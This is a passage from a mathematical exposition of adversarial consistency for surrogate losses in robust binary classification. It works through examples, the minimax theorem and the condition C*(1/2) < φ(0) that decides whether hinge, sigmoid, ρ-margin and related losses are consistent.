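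Meunier and colleagues showed that a loss that is calibrated in the standard sense can fail this test only at η = 1/2. To see why, suppose that η ≠ 1/2 and that the worst-case conditional risk at x is within δ of C*(η). At each point x′ of the ball, the ordinary conditional risk C(η, f(x′)) is no larger than the worst-case one, so it is also within δ of C*(η). If δ is small enough, standard calibration then implies that f predicts the more likely label at every point of the ball, so the adversary can't change the prediction.

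When the labels are noiseless, η(x) is 0 or 1 at every input, so the hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses pass the test at every input that occurs in the data. Without an adversary, this would make them consistent on that distribution, because minimizability turns a statement about each input into a statement about the average. That step is missing when there is an adversary. Meunier and colleagues found non-convex losses that pass the test for every η but could not prove them consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed later settled whether they are consistent with an argument about the whole distribution.

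### Two inputs with noiseless labels

Let the data consist of the input −1 with label −1 and the input +1 with label +1, each with probability 1/2. Let φ be a convex loss with a negative slope at 0, such as any of the four above.

When ε = 0.5, the perturbation balls are the intervals from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5, which do not overlap. We can choose f separately on each, so minimizability still holds. For example, setting f = −1 on the left interval and f = 1 on the right one gives an adversarial hinge risk of 0.

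Every minimizing sequence also leads to a robust classifier here. If the adversary can force a mistake on an input, the largest loss in the ball around that input is at least φ(0), because φ is at least φ(0) whenever the margin is zero or negative. The surrogate risk then exceeds its minimum by at least half the difference between φ(0) and the infimum of φ. For the hinge loss, this lower bound is 1/2, so any function with an adversarial hinge risk below 1/2 has an adversarial classification risk of 0.

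Now let ε = 1.5. The balls become the intervals from −2.5 to 0.5 and from −0.5 to 2.5. They overlap between −0.5 and 0.5, so the adversary can move both inputs to 0. Since f predicts only one label at 0, it fails on at least one input. The adversarial classification risk is therefore at least 1/2, and a constant classifier attains this value.

To find the lowest surrogate risk, write a = f(0). The adversary can move the input +1 to 0, where its loss is φ(a), and the input −1 to 0, where its loss is φ(−a). Hence

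adversarial surrogate risk of f ≥ ½ φ(a) + ½ φ(−a) ≥ φ(0)

where the last step uses convexity. The function f(x) = 0 attains φ(0), so this is the minimum.

Consider the functions

f_n(x) = 1/n if x > 0, and −1/n if x ≤ 0

or sign(x)/n for short. They label both unaltered inputs correctly, so their ordinary error rate is 0. But the adversary can move +1 to −0.5 and −1 to 0.5, and f_n then gives the wrong label both times. The adversarial classification risk of f_n is 1 for every n. The largest loss in each ball is φ(−1/n) once n is large, so the adversarial surrogate risk tends to φ(0), its minimum. Every convex loss with a negative slope at 0 is therefore inconsistent on these noiseless data.

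| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the balls | none | from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Lowest adversarial classification risk | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial classification risk of f_n | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the separate infima, hinge | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest adversarial hinge risk | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show where minimizability fails. At ε = 1.5, the constant function 1 brings the worst-case hinge loss at the input +1 to 0, and the constant function −1 does the same at the input −1, so the average of the two infima is 0. No single f can reach 0 at both inputs, because it would have to be both at least 1 and at most −1 everywhere in the overlap. The true infimum is 1. The two values are also 0 and 1 for the exponential and squared losses, and 0 and log 2 for the logistic loss.

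This gap also explains why passing the one-point test does not help. The test guarantees something about an input only if the worst-case conditional risk there is close to C*(η), which is 0 for both inputs here. Since the average hinge loss can never fall below 1, at least one input always has a risk of at least 1. The test's guarantee therefore never covers both inputs at once, even along a minimizing sequence.

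Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that an adversarial classification risk of 0 is possible only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart. The inputs in the example are 2 apart, so they meet this condition in the case where 2ε is 1 but not in the case where 2ε is 3.

### The scores on the data need not be small

In the coin-flip counterexamples, the scores shrink to 0 at every input. One might hope to notice such a function by its lack of confidence. But in the two-point example, the scores have to be small only in the overlap, where there are no data. Change f_n as follows:

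- g_n(x) = 1 for x > 0.5
- g_n(x) = f_n(x) for x from −0.5 to 0.5
- g_n(x) = −1 for x < −0.5

On unaltered inputs, g_n's error rate and hinge risk are both 0, the lowest possible values. Its adversarial hinge risk is 1 + 1/n, which tends to the minimum as n grows, but its adversarial classification risk is still 1.

As with the coin flips, the linear functions f(x) = x/n fail too. Their adversarial hinge risk here is 1 + 0.5/n.

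For ε = 1.5, a decision boundary at 0 is among the worst choices, even though it is as far as possible from both inputs. Suppose a classifier predicts +1 to the right of a threshold t and −1 elsewhere. If t is at least −0.5 and less than 0.5, both balls contain both predictions, so the adversary can cause an error on both inputs. If t = 0.6, the ball around −1 lies entirely on the correct side, and the adversary can cause an error only on the input +1. This classifier still labels both unaltered inputs correctly, and its adversarial classification risk is 1/2, the lowest possible. The surrogate risk is nearly the same for thresholds 0 and 0.6 when the scores near them are tiny.

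### Turning the attack into a new distribution

We can't choose the best score at each original input, so we compute the lowest adversarial surrogate risk by first applying the attack to the data and then choosing the best score at each point where the attacked data lie.

We describe the data by two class distributions, one for inputs with label +1 and one for inputs with label −1. Each has a total mass equal to the probability of its label. An attack replaces them with two perturbed class distributions, each within ε of the original in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, so we can turn the original into the perturbed one without moving any mass further than ε. The attack may split the mass at one input and send the parts to different places. The more common Wasserstein distance of order 1 limits only the average distance moved, so it would let an adversary move a few inputs much further than ε.

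Frank and Niles-Weed show that

adversarial surrogate risk of f = highest ordinary surrogate risk of f over all attacks

The strongest attack moves each input to the point in its ball where the loss is highest. If no such point exists, an attack can get as close as we like to the supremum of the loss over the ball. So instead of taking a maximum over each ball, we can treat the adversary as choosing a data distribution.

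Training for robustness then becomes a game in which the learner chooses f to lower the surrogate risk and the adversary chooses an attack to raise it. In the definition of the adversarial risk, the learner moves first and the adversary responds. If the adversary instead moves first, the attack is fixed and the learner faces an ordinary classification problem, where minimizability holds. The infimum of the surrogate risk over f is then the average of C*(η′) over the attacked data, where η′ is the label probability after the attack.

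Moving second can't be a disadvantage, so the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is at least as high as this average for every attack. The minimax theorem says that the best attack achieves equality:

lowest adversarial surrogate risk = highest average of C*(η′) over all attacks

Pydi and Jog proved the corresponding theorem for the classification error, with min(η′, 1 − η′) in place of C*(η′). Frank and Niles-Weed extended it to surrogate losses that are nonnegative and nonincreasing and tend to 0 as the margin grows. They also proved that some attack attains the highest value. Their result applies to distributions without densities, such as the two-point example.

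The adversarial surrogate risk is not convex in f when φ is not convex, so the standard duality theorems don't apply directly. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore replace φ(f) and φ(−f) with two separate nonnegative functions, h₁ and h₀, and require only that η h₁ + (1 − η) h₀ is at least C*(η) at every point and for every η. This makes the problem convex. They then prove that allowing h₁ and h₀ that don't come from a single f does not lower the minimum.

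### The label probability after the attack

An optimal attack is one that attains the highest value, and η* is the label probability it produces. In the two-point example with ε = 1.5, the optimal attack moves both inputs to 0. All the attacked data then lie at one point, half with each label, so η* = 1/2 there. The average of C*(η*) is C*(1/2) = φ(0), which agrees with the direct calculation. With ε = 0.5, no attack can move the two inputs to the same point, so every η′ is 0 or 1 and the average of C*(η′) is the infimum of φ.

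The original data have no label noise and no inputs at 0, so the adversary created the tie. Adversaries generally gain by mixing the classes. For each α, C(η, α) is linear in η, so C*(η), the infimum over α, is concave in η. Moving inputs with different label probabilities to the same point therefore never lowers the average of C*, and usually raises it. C* is also symmetric about 1/2, so it is highest there.

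If the classes are unequal, they need not end up tied. Keep ε = 1.5, but let the input +1 have probability 2/3 and the input −1 have probability 1/3. One attack moves everything to 0, where the label probability becomes 2/3. Another moves all of the −1 inputs but only half of the +1 mass, which gives an exact tie at 0 and leaves the remaining third of the data with η′ = 1. The learner's best risks after each attack are:

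| Attack | η′ at 0 | Hinge | Exponential | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything to 0 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.943 | 0.333 |
| Move half of the +1 mass | 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Moving everything is optimal for the exponential loss, the hinge loss and the classification error. The attack that creates a tie is optimal for the hinge loss and the classification error, but not for the exponential loss. A distribution can therefore have several optimal attacks, only some of which contain ties. Frank connects these ties to the adversarial Bayes classifier, which is unique, in a suitable sense, exactly when some optimal attack has ties with probability 0.

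More generally, Frank and Niles-Weed proved that some attacks are optimal for all the losses in their theorem at once, and so depend on the data and ε but not on the loss. They suggest that this might explain transfer attacks, in which an altered input made to fool one neural network also fools another. An optimal attack does the most possible damage to every function that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk, so two networks that both come close to the minimum might share the same weak points. Their theorem doesn't prove this, since it concerns exact minimizers over all measurable functions. How to compute the optimal attacks is also an open problem.

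### Two conditions on a minimizing sequence

The minimax theorem gives the lowest risk, but consistency is a question about sequences that approach it. Let f_n be a minimizing sequence of the adversarial surrogate risk, and fix an optimal attack. Then

adversarial surrogate risk of f_n ≥ ordinary surrogate risk of f_n on the attacked data ≥ average of C*(η*)

The left inequality holds because no attack can raise the loss beyond the maximum in each ball. The right one holds because no score has a conditional risk below C*. By the minimax theorem, the average on the right is the lowest adversarial surrogate risk, and the risk on the left tends to it. Both gaps must therefore vanish, which gives two conditions that Frank and Niles-Weed call approximate complementary slackness:

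- **Score condition:** the average of C(η*, f_n) over the attacked data tends to the average of C*(η*). In other words, f_n becomes nearly optimal for the attacked data, as if there were no adversary.
- **Attack condition:** for each label, the average of the largest loss in the ball around each original input, minus the average loss on the attacked data, tends to 0. In other words, the optimal attack becomes nearly the most damaging attack on f_n.

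Conversely, any sequence that meets both conditions is a minimizing sequence.

The score condition restricts f_n only where the attacked data lie, which in the equal-weight two-point example is the single point 0. The attack condition must control f_n on the rest of the two balls, which together cover the interval from −2.5 to 2.5. So even if we know η*, choosing the best score for each value of η* does not by itself give us a robust function.

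Frank and Niles-Weed prove a matching statement for the classification error. Suppose a sequence meets both conditions with the error in place of the surrogate loss. The attack condition implies that its adversarial classification risk nearly equals its ordinary error rate on the attacked data. The score condition implies that this error rate nearly equals the average of min(η*, 1 − η*). Pydi and Jog's theorem shows that this average can't exceed the lowest adversarial classification risk, so the sequence minimizes that risk.

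We can then prove a loss consistent by showing that the two surrogate conditions imply the two error conditions. For the score condition, this follows from standard calibration, because classifying the attacked data is an ordinary classification problem, but the attack condition is difficult.

### Where the jump at 0 breaks the argument

The surrogate loss is continuous, so two scores close to 0 have nearly the same loss even if their signs differ. The error, however, jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses 0. A classifier can therefore be right at the attacked position and wrong at the worst point of the ball, even though the surrogate losses at the two points are almost equal.

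We can see this in the equal-weight two-point example with ε = 1.5. The optimal attack moves both inputs to 0, and f_100 has the score −0.01 there:

| For f_100 | Worst point in the ball | At 0, after the optimal attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, input +1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Hinge loss, input −1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Error, input +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error, input −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

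For general n, the hinge gap at the input −1 is 2/n, which goes to 0 as n grows, so the attack condition holds for the hinge loss. The error gap stays at 1 because f_n still labels the input correctly when it is moved to 0, but an adversary trying to cause an error can move it slightly further, to the right of 0. On the attacked data, f_n has an error rate of 1/2, the best possible, but its adversarial classification risk is 1.

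The score condition alone is therefore not enough. Meunier and colleagues proved, for a family of bounded losses, that minimizing sequences always reach the lowest possible error rate on the optimally attacked data. But they described this result as much weaker than consistency, and the family includes losses that are not consistent.

The attack condition is easy to overlook. In 2022, Frank and Niles-Weed claimed in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* that, for data with densities, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also adversarially consistent. Their proof checked the scores on the attacked data and treated that as sufficient for the classification error. Their 2023 paper includes the attack condition and reaches a different conclusion. Its coin-flip example on a ball has a density and contradicts the 2022 claim.

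For an exact minimizer, the gap in the attack condition is 0, so no point in the ball can have a higher surrogate loss than the attacked position. In the equal-weight example, an exact minimizer f must then satisfy f(x) ≥ f(0) throughout the ball around +1 and f(x) ≤ f(0) throughout the ball around −1, at least for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. The adversary therefore can't force an error on the input +1 if f(0) is positive, or on the input −1 if it isn't, so the adversarial classification risk is 1/2, the lowest possible.

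The argument also works for minimizing sequences if the scores on the attacked data stay away from 0. In the example with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, with the exponential loss and the attack that moves everything to 0, the score condition implies that f_n(0) tends to ½ log 2 ≈ 0.347. This is the minimizing score at η* = 2/3, and its loss on the label +1 is about 0.707. By the attack condition, the largest loss in the ball around the input +1 also tends to this value. A zero or negative score anywhere in that ball would give a loss of at least 1, so for large n, f_n is positive throughout the ball and the adversary can succeed only on the input −1. The adversarial classification risk is then 1/3, the lowest possible.

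With equal probabilities, the minimizing score at 0 is 0 and the loss there is 1, which is also the value at which errors begin, so there is no gap to prevent the score from taking the wrong sign within the ball. In both versions of the example, the original labels are noiseless and every input passes the one-point test, but η* at 0 is 2/3 in one and 1/2 in the other.

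## Is convexity itself the obstacle?

In the example with equal probabilities, consistency fails because a score of 0 minimizes the expected loss when the classes are equally likely. This is true of every convex loss and of some, but not all, non-convex losses. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when it lacks this property, so convexity itself does not determine consistency.

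### The exact condition

Their theorem covers every margin loss φ that is continuous and nonnegative, never increases, and tends to 0 as the margin grows. For any such loss and any ε > 0,

φ is adversarially consistent if and only if C*(1/2) < φ(0)

The requirements that φ is nonnegative and tends to 0 exclude very little. If a loss never increases and is bounded below, we can subtract its limit from it. This lowers C*(1/2) and φ(0) by the same amount and doesn't change which sequences minimize the risk. The requirement that φ never increases excludes some losses, including the squared loss, but the squared loss is still inconsistent because the coin-flip counterexample applies to every continuous loss with C*(1/2) = φ(0).

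That counterexample proves the "only if" half of the theorem. As far as Frank and Niles-Weed know, the proof of the "if" half was the first to show that minimizing a loss leads to robust classifiers for a wide range of distributions.

Suppose an input has two equally likely labels, and compare the score 0 with a positive score α. Choosing α instead of 0 lowers the loss by φ(0) − φ(α) if the label is +1 and raises it by φ(−α) − φ(0) if the label is −1. The condition holds exactly when the decrease exceeds the increase for some α, so that committing to a label gives a lower expected loss than a score of 0. With a convex loss, the increase is always at least as large as the decrease.

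### Six losses

Two non-convex losses show what convexity does and doesn't explain. The sigmoid loss is

φ(α) = 1/(1 + e^α)

It falls smoothly from 1 for very negative margins to 0 for very positive ones. Shifting it to the right by τ > 0 gives 1/(1 + e^(α − τ)). The ρ-margin loss, for a fixed ρ > 0, is

φ(α) = min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0))

It equals 1 for every margin up to 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at the margin ρ, and stays there.

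| Loss | Convex? | φ(0) | C*(1/2) | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | yes | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | yes | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Exponential | yes | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | no | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | no | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

All six are consistent when ε = 0.

A nonconvex loss can also be inconsistent, as the sigmoid loss shows. Its values at α and −α add up to 1, so C(1/2, α) = 1/2 for every score α, including 0. On the coin-flip data, the functions f_n with scores of 1/n and −1/n therefore show that it is inconsistent, as they do for the hinge loss.

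Meunier and colleagues had already ruled out every loss that is a constant plus an odd function, meaning a function whose value at −α is minus its value at α. For these losses, C(1/2, α) is the same at every score α. They include the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at the margin −1 to 0 at the margin 1.

Shifting the sigmoid and ramp losses fixes both. Shifting the sigmoid to the right by 1 raises its value at 0 from 0.5 to 0.731. But C*(1/2) stays at 0.5, because for very large α the loss is still almost 0 for one label and almost 1 for the other. The ramp loss shifted by 1 is the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 2. When the two labels are equally likely, the ρ-margin loss has a conditional risk of 1 at a score of 0 and 1/2 at any score with absolute value at least ρ.

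### Why adjusting a convex loss doesn't help

A shift makes the sigmoid loss consistent, but not the hinge, logistic or exponential loss, because their φ(0) and C*(1/2) stay equal. Shifting the hinge loss by 1 gives max(2 − α, 0), which has φ(0) = 2. For scores between −2 and 2, the average of 2 − α and 2 + α is also 2, so C*(1/2) rises to 2 as well. For the logistic loss, the same shift raises both values from 0.693 to 1.313. Shifting the exponential loss multiplies it by a constant, so both values grow by the same factor.

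Rescaling can't make an inconsistent loss consistent, whether or not the loss is convex. Replacing φ(α) with aφ(bα), where a and b are positive, multiplies both φ(0) and C*(1/2) by a, so a strict inequality between them stays strict and an equality stays an equality. For instance, making the sigmoid steeper leaves it inconsistent.

We can smooth a loss, for example to round off the corner of the hinge, by replacing its value at each margin with an average over nearby margins. The result is an average of shifted copies of φ, so it is convex if φ is. The sum of two convex losses is also convex. Any adjusted loss that is still convex satisfies C*(1/2) = φ(0), where φ now denotes the adjusted loss, so it is not consistent for adversarially robust classification.

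Capping the hinge loss does break its convexity. Let

φ(α) = min(K, max(1 − α, 0))

so that no mistake, however confident, costs more than K. For K = 1, this is the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1. The effect depends on the height of the cap:

| Cap K | φ(0) | C*(1/2) | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | no |
| none | 1 | 1 | no |

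With K = 1.9, the capped hinge loss is identical to the hinge loss at every margin above −0.9, so the two have the same slope at 0 and the same value on every correct prediction, yet only the capped loss is adversarially consistent. With K = 3, the capped loss is still nonconvex, but it is not adversarially consistent. The threshold is K = 2 because, when both labels are equally likely, a large score gives a loss of 0 or K, for an average of K/2, which is less than φ(0) = 1 only when K < 2.

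The same reasoning applies to every loss in the theorem. A loss is adversarially consistent if its value for a very confident mistake is less than twice its value for a score of 0. This condition is not necessary, and a consistent loss can even be unbounded. For example, the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 can be changed to equal −α for margins α below −1. The scores 1 and −1 still have a conditional risk of 1/2 when both classes are equally likely, compared with 1 for the score 0.

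### Why the condition is sufficient

For the "if" half, suppose that C*(1/2) < φ(0), and let f_n be a minimizing sequence of the adversarial surrogate risk. We need to show that the adversarial classification risk of f_n also tends to its minimum. The slackness conditions describe how f_n behaves under an optimal attack. The difficulty is that scores close to 0 can change sign within a ball with almost no increase in surrogate risk. Frank and Niles-Weed rule out such scores in four steps.

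**Step 1: no minimizing score is near 0, whatever the value of η.** Let a be the smallest nonnegative score that minimizes C(1/2, α), where a may be +∞. The score 0 is not a minimizer, so a > 0. For other values of η, split the conditional risk into two parts:

C(η, α) = ½ [φ(α) + φ(−α)] + (η − ½) [φ(α) − φ(−α)]

Take η > 1/2 and a score α strictly between −a and a. The term ½ [φ(α) + φ(−α)], the conditional risk at a tie, is higher at α than at a. The other term never increases as the score grows, so it is at least as high at α as at a. The conditional risk is therefore strictly lower at a than at α. For η < 1/2, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that the risk is lower at −a than at α. So no score strictly between −a and a minimizes the conditional risk for any η.

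For the ρ-margin loss, a = ρ. For the shifted sigmoid loss, a = +∞, so its conditional risk keeps falling as the score moves further from 0. The logistic loss has no such a, because its minimizing score passes continuously through 0 as η passes 1/2.

The same split shows that a minimizing score has the right sign when η ≠ 1/2. The condition C*(1/2) < φ(0) therefore also implies ordinary consistency. Frank and Niles-Weed remark that this simple test seems to have been unknown, despite the large literature on the subject.

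**Step 2: scores near 0 have an excess risk of at least some fixed amount.** There are numbers c > 0 and δ > 0 such that

C(η, α) ≥ C*(η) + δ

for every score α from −c to c and every η from 0 to 1. To find them, pick any c smaller than a. The difference C(η, α) − C*(η) is then positive for all these values. It is also continuous, and both variables range over closed, bounded intervals, so it has a smallest value, which is positive. We can also choose c so that φ(c) < φ(0).

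For the ρ-margin loss, c = ρ/2 and δ = 1/4 work. The excess risk is smallest when both labels are equally likely and the score is ρ/2, where the conditional risk is 3/4 and the minimum is 1/2.

The bound has to hold for all η with the same δ, and no such δ exists for the hinge loss. Its minimizing scores stay far from 0 whenever η ≠ 1/2, but the excess risk of a score of 0 is |2η − 1|, which shrinks to 0 as η approaches 1/2.

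**Step 3. Under an optimal attack, the probability that f_n gives a score between −c and c tends to 0.** By the score condition, the average excess of C(η*, f_n) over C*(η*) on the attacked data tends to 0. Every attacked input with a score between −c and c has an excess of at least δ. If the average excess is r, such inputs therefore have a probability of at most r/δ, however many ties the attack has created. With the ρ-margin loss and r = 0.01, for example, at most 4% of the attacked data can have a score within ρ/2 of 0.

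**Step 4. The jump in the error at 0 no longer matters.** Take an input x with label +1 that the optimal attack moves to x*. If the adversary can force an error on x, some point in the ball around x has a score of 0 or less, so the largest loss in the ball is at least φ(0). By the attack condition, the probability that this largest loss differs from the loss at x* by φ(0) − φ(c) or more tends to 0.

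If they differ by less than that, the loss at x* is greater than φ(c), so the score at x* is below c. But by step 3, scores from −c to c almost never occur on the attacked data, so in all but a vanishing fraction of cases the score is below −c and the classifier is already wrong at x*. The same argument works for the label −1.

So for nearly every input on which the adversary can force an error, f_n misclassifies the point to which the optimal attack moves that input. This is the attack condition for the classification error. The score condition follows from ordinary consistency, so f_n also minimizes the adversarial classification risk.

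We can watch this happen in the example with the inputs −1 and +1, equal probabilities and ε = 1.5. The adversarial risks of the functions f_n(x) = sign(x)/n are:

| | Risk of f_100 | Lowest achievable | Excess of f_n as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.01 | 1 | tends to 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5025 | 0.5 | tends to 0 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0.733 | 0.5 | tends to 0.231 |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | stays at 0.5 |
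| Classification error | 1 | 0.5 | stays at 0.5 |

For the shifted sigmoid and the ρ-margin loss, f_n is no longer a minimizing sequence. A function can get close to the minimum only if its score is well away from 0 at the point 0, where the two balls overlap. The attack condition then forces the function to predict a single label throughout one of the balls.

### The one-point test gives the right answer

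A year before this theorem, Meunier and colleagues reached nearly the same condition through adversarial calibration. They proved that if a continuous margin loss is adversarially calibrated, it is calibrated in the standard sense and 0 does not minimize C(1/2, α). They also proved the converse for losses that never increase and strictly decrease near 0.

The condition that 0 does not minimize C(1/2, α) is equivalent to C*(1/2) < φ(0). For losses that meet the assumptions of Frank and Niles-Weed, standard calibration then follows from step 1, so it isn't a separate requirement. Where both theorems apply, the conditions for calibration at one point and for consistency are identical.

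The agreement extends to the ρ-margin loss, even though it is flat to the left of 0 and so falls outside the converse proved by Meunier and colleagues. For any loss that meets the assumptions of Frank and Niles-Weed:

- If φ is adversarially consistent, it is adversarially calibrated, as every consistent loss must be.
- If φ is adversarially calibrated, then C*(1/2) < φ(0), by the result of Meunier and colleagues.
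- If C*(1/2) < φ(0), then φ is adversarially consistent, by the theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed.

Adversarial calibration and adversarial consistency are therefore equivalent for these losses over all measurable functions, just as standard calibration and consistency are equivalent without an adversary.

This does not conflict with the two-point example, where the hinge loss passes the test at both inputs and still fails. There we ran the test only at the label probabilities in the data, 0 and 1. Adversarial calibration requires a loss to pass for every η, and the hinge loss fails at η = 1/2, the label probability that the attack creates.

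Despite the equivalence, the one-point argument is not a valid proof of consistency. In the same example, minimizability fails for the ρ-margin loss too, because its infimum is 0 at each input separately but its lowest adversarial risk is 1/2. The loss is still consistent, but proving this requires analyzing the attacked data.

Meunier and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the shifted sigmoid. They showed that it and a class of similarly shifted losses are adversarially calibrated, and conjectured that these losses are consistent. Their weaker result about the optimally attacked data does not use the shift, and they suspected that a proof of consistency would need it. Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem confirms the conjecture. The shift raises φ(0) above C*(1/2), which keeps the scores on the attacked data away from 0.

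## For which data distributions does a convex loss still work?

A loss is inconsistent if it fails on even one distribution, but someone training a classifier only needs it to work on theirs. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses are adversarially consistent for some distributions but not for others. Frank found the exact condition for consistency when the distribution has a density. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) distinguishes this theorem, which concerns convex losses at a fixed distribution, from Frank and Niles-Weed's characterization of consistency uniformly over distributions.

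### When some classifier is perfectly robust

The easiest case is a distribution for which some classifier has an adversarial classification risk of 0. Meunier and colleagues proved that every margin loss calibrated for standard classification is adversarially consistent for such a distribution.

The first step of the proof is to show that the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is the infimum of φ. No function can have a lower risk, because φ is never below its infimum. To get close to this bound, the proof uses a function that equals a wherever the perfectly robust classifier predicts +1 and −a wherever it predicts −1, with a chosen so that φ(a) is close to the infimum. For almost every input, the classifier predicts the correct label throughout the surrounding ball, so the largest loss in the ball is φ(a).

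Standard calibration then gives a δ > 0 such that the loss on every wrong prediction is at least δ above the infimum. If the adversary can force a mistake on an input, the largest loss in the ball around that input is also at least δ above the infimum. So if f has excess adversarial surrogate risk r, its adversarial classification risk is at most r/δ, which tends to 0 along a minimizing sequence.

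For the hinge, exponential and squared losses, the infimum is 0 and every wrong prediction has a loss of at least 1, so the adversarial classification risk is at most r. For the logistic loss, the bound is r/log 2, or about 1.44r. Frank gives the general constant, 1/φ(0), for losses that never increase and tend to 0.

A perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the two classes are more than 2ε apart. If the data have a density, a distance of exactly 2ε is enough. For example, suppose the labels are equally likely, the −1 inputs are uniform on the interval from −1.1 to −0.1, and the +1 inputs are uniform on the interval from 0.1 to 1.1. For every ε up to 0.1, a threshold at 0 has an adversarial classification risk of 0. At ε = 0.1, an attack can move only the endpoints −0.1 and 0.1 to the threshold, and they have probability 0. Convex losses with a negative slope at 0 are therefore consistent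 on these data for every ε up to 0.1.

### Unique up to harmless changes

For larger ε, some error is unavoidable, and the number of adversarial Bayes classifiers begins to matter. There are nearly always many, because we can usually change some labels without affecting the risk. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) therefore defines a weaker kind of uniqueness.

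Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every way of relabeling the points where they disagree gives another adversarial Bayes classifier. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

One of Frank's examples shows that two classifiers can disagree on some inputs and both be optimal. The −1 inputs have density 1/5 on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, the +1 inputs have density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1, and ε = 1/8. Always predicting +1 is optimal, with a risk of 0.1, the total probability of the label −1. Relabelling any set of points between −1/8 and 1/8 as −1 leaves the risk at 0.1, because the adversary can still move almost every −1 input to a point labelled +1 and can't move any +1 input into the relabelled set.

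For the two uniform classes at ε = 0.2, however, the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique up to degeneracy. A classifier that predicts +1 to the right of a threshold t has the same risk, 0.1, for every t from −0.1 to 0.1, because moving t to the right exposes more +1 inputs to attack and protects equally many −1 inputs. The classifiers with thresholds −0.1 and 0.1 disagree between those two points, and the labels there affect the risk. If we predict +1 from −0.1 to 0 and −1 from 0 to 0.1, the adversary can force an error on every input within 0.3 of the origin, and the risk doubles to 0.2.

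### Frank's theorem

Frank makes these assumptions:

- The data distribution has a density.
- The loss φ is continuous, never increases, and tends to 0 as the margin grows.
- C*(1/2) = φ(0), which holds for every convex loss.
- φ is consistent without an adversary. For a convex loss, this means that φ is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope.

Under these assumptions,

φ is adversarially consistent for the distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy

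The hinge, logistic and exponential losses meet the conditions on φ, but the squared loss doesn't. The uniqueness condition depends on the data, the norm and ε, but not on φ, so on any distribution with a density the first three losses are either all consistent or all inconsistent.

To check uniqueness, we don't have to examine every possible relabelling. Frank proved that, for data with a density and ε > 0, it is equivalent to each of two simpler conditions:

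- Some optimal attack produces ties, meaning places where η* = 1/2, with probability 0.
- All adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same adversarial error on the inputs with label +1. Since they have the same total risk, their errors on the label −1 must then agree too.

The uniform classes at ε = 0.2 fail the test on errors because all the errors are on +1 inputs when the threshold is 0.1 and on −1 inputs when it is −0.1.

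The condition on ties explains why uniqueness matters for a surrogate loss. Wherever η* differs from 1/2 by at least some fixed amount, a nearly optimal score can't be close to 0. This rules out tiny scores of mixed sign, as with the consistent non-convex losses. If ties have probability 0, regions where η* is very close to 1/2 also have very little probability, and they don't affect the risk in the limit. But if the attack can't avoid ties, a score of 0 is optimal in the tied region for a convex loss. Scores of 1/n and −1/n are then nearly optimal too, and their signs can follow any labelling of that region, including a bad one.

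We can see this with the uniform classes at ε = 0.2. An optimal attack moves the −1 inputs between −0.3 and −0.1 to the right by 0.2, and the +1 inputs between 0.1 and 0.3 to the left by 0.2. Both groups then lie between −0.1 and 0.1 with equal density, so η* = 1/2 there. Now let

- f_n(x) = −1 for x < −0.1
- f_n(x) = 1/n for x from −0.1 to 0
- f_n(x) = −1/n for x above 0 and up to 0.1
- f_n(x) = 1 for x > 0.1

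The adversarial hinge risk of f_n is 0.2(1 + 1/n), which tends to the lowest achievable value, 0.2, as n grows. Its adversarial classification risk is 0.2 for every n, twice the lowest achievable value. On unaltered inputs, f_n makes no mistakes and has a hinge loss of 0.

One half of the theorem doesn't require the distribution to have a density. If some optimal attack for φ produces ties with probability 0, then φ is adversarially consistent for the distribution, even when all the probability is on a few points. This covers distributions that have a perfectly robust classifier, because no attack can produce ties there. It also covers the inputs +1 and −1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, where an optimal attack moves both to a point with η* = 2/3.

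### Two Gaussian classes

In the next example, the classes overlap. The labels are equally likely, the −1 inputs are normally distributed around −1, and the +1 inputs are normally distributed around 1, both with variance 1. Without an adversary, the best classifier has its threshold at 0 and an error rate of 0.159.

To find the adversarial Bayes classifiers, we can use a method that Frank developed for data on a line. Let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the probability of its label. If we move a threshold t slightly to the right, the adversary gains +1 inputs near t + ε and loses −1 inputs near t − ε. At the best threshold these changes must balance, so

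p₁(t + ε) = p₀(t − ε)

Frank proved that, when the data have a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier on a line is equivalent up to degeneracy to one that divides the line into intervals longer than 2ε. Where the densities are continuous, each boundary between intervals satisfies one of two mirror-image equations, depending on which side is labeled +1. We therefore only need to compare the classifiers these equations allow.

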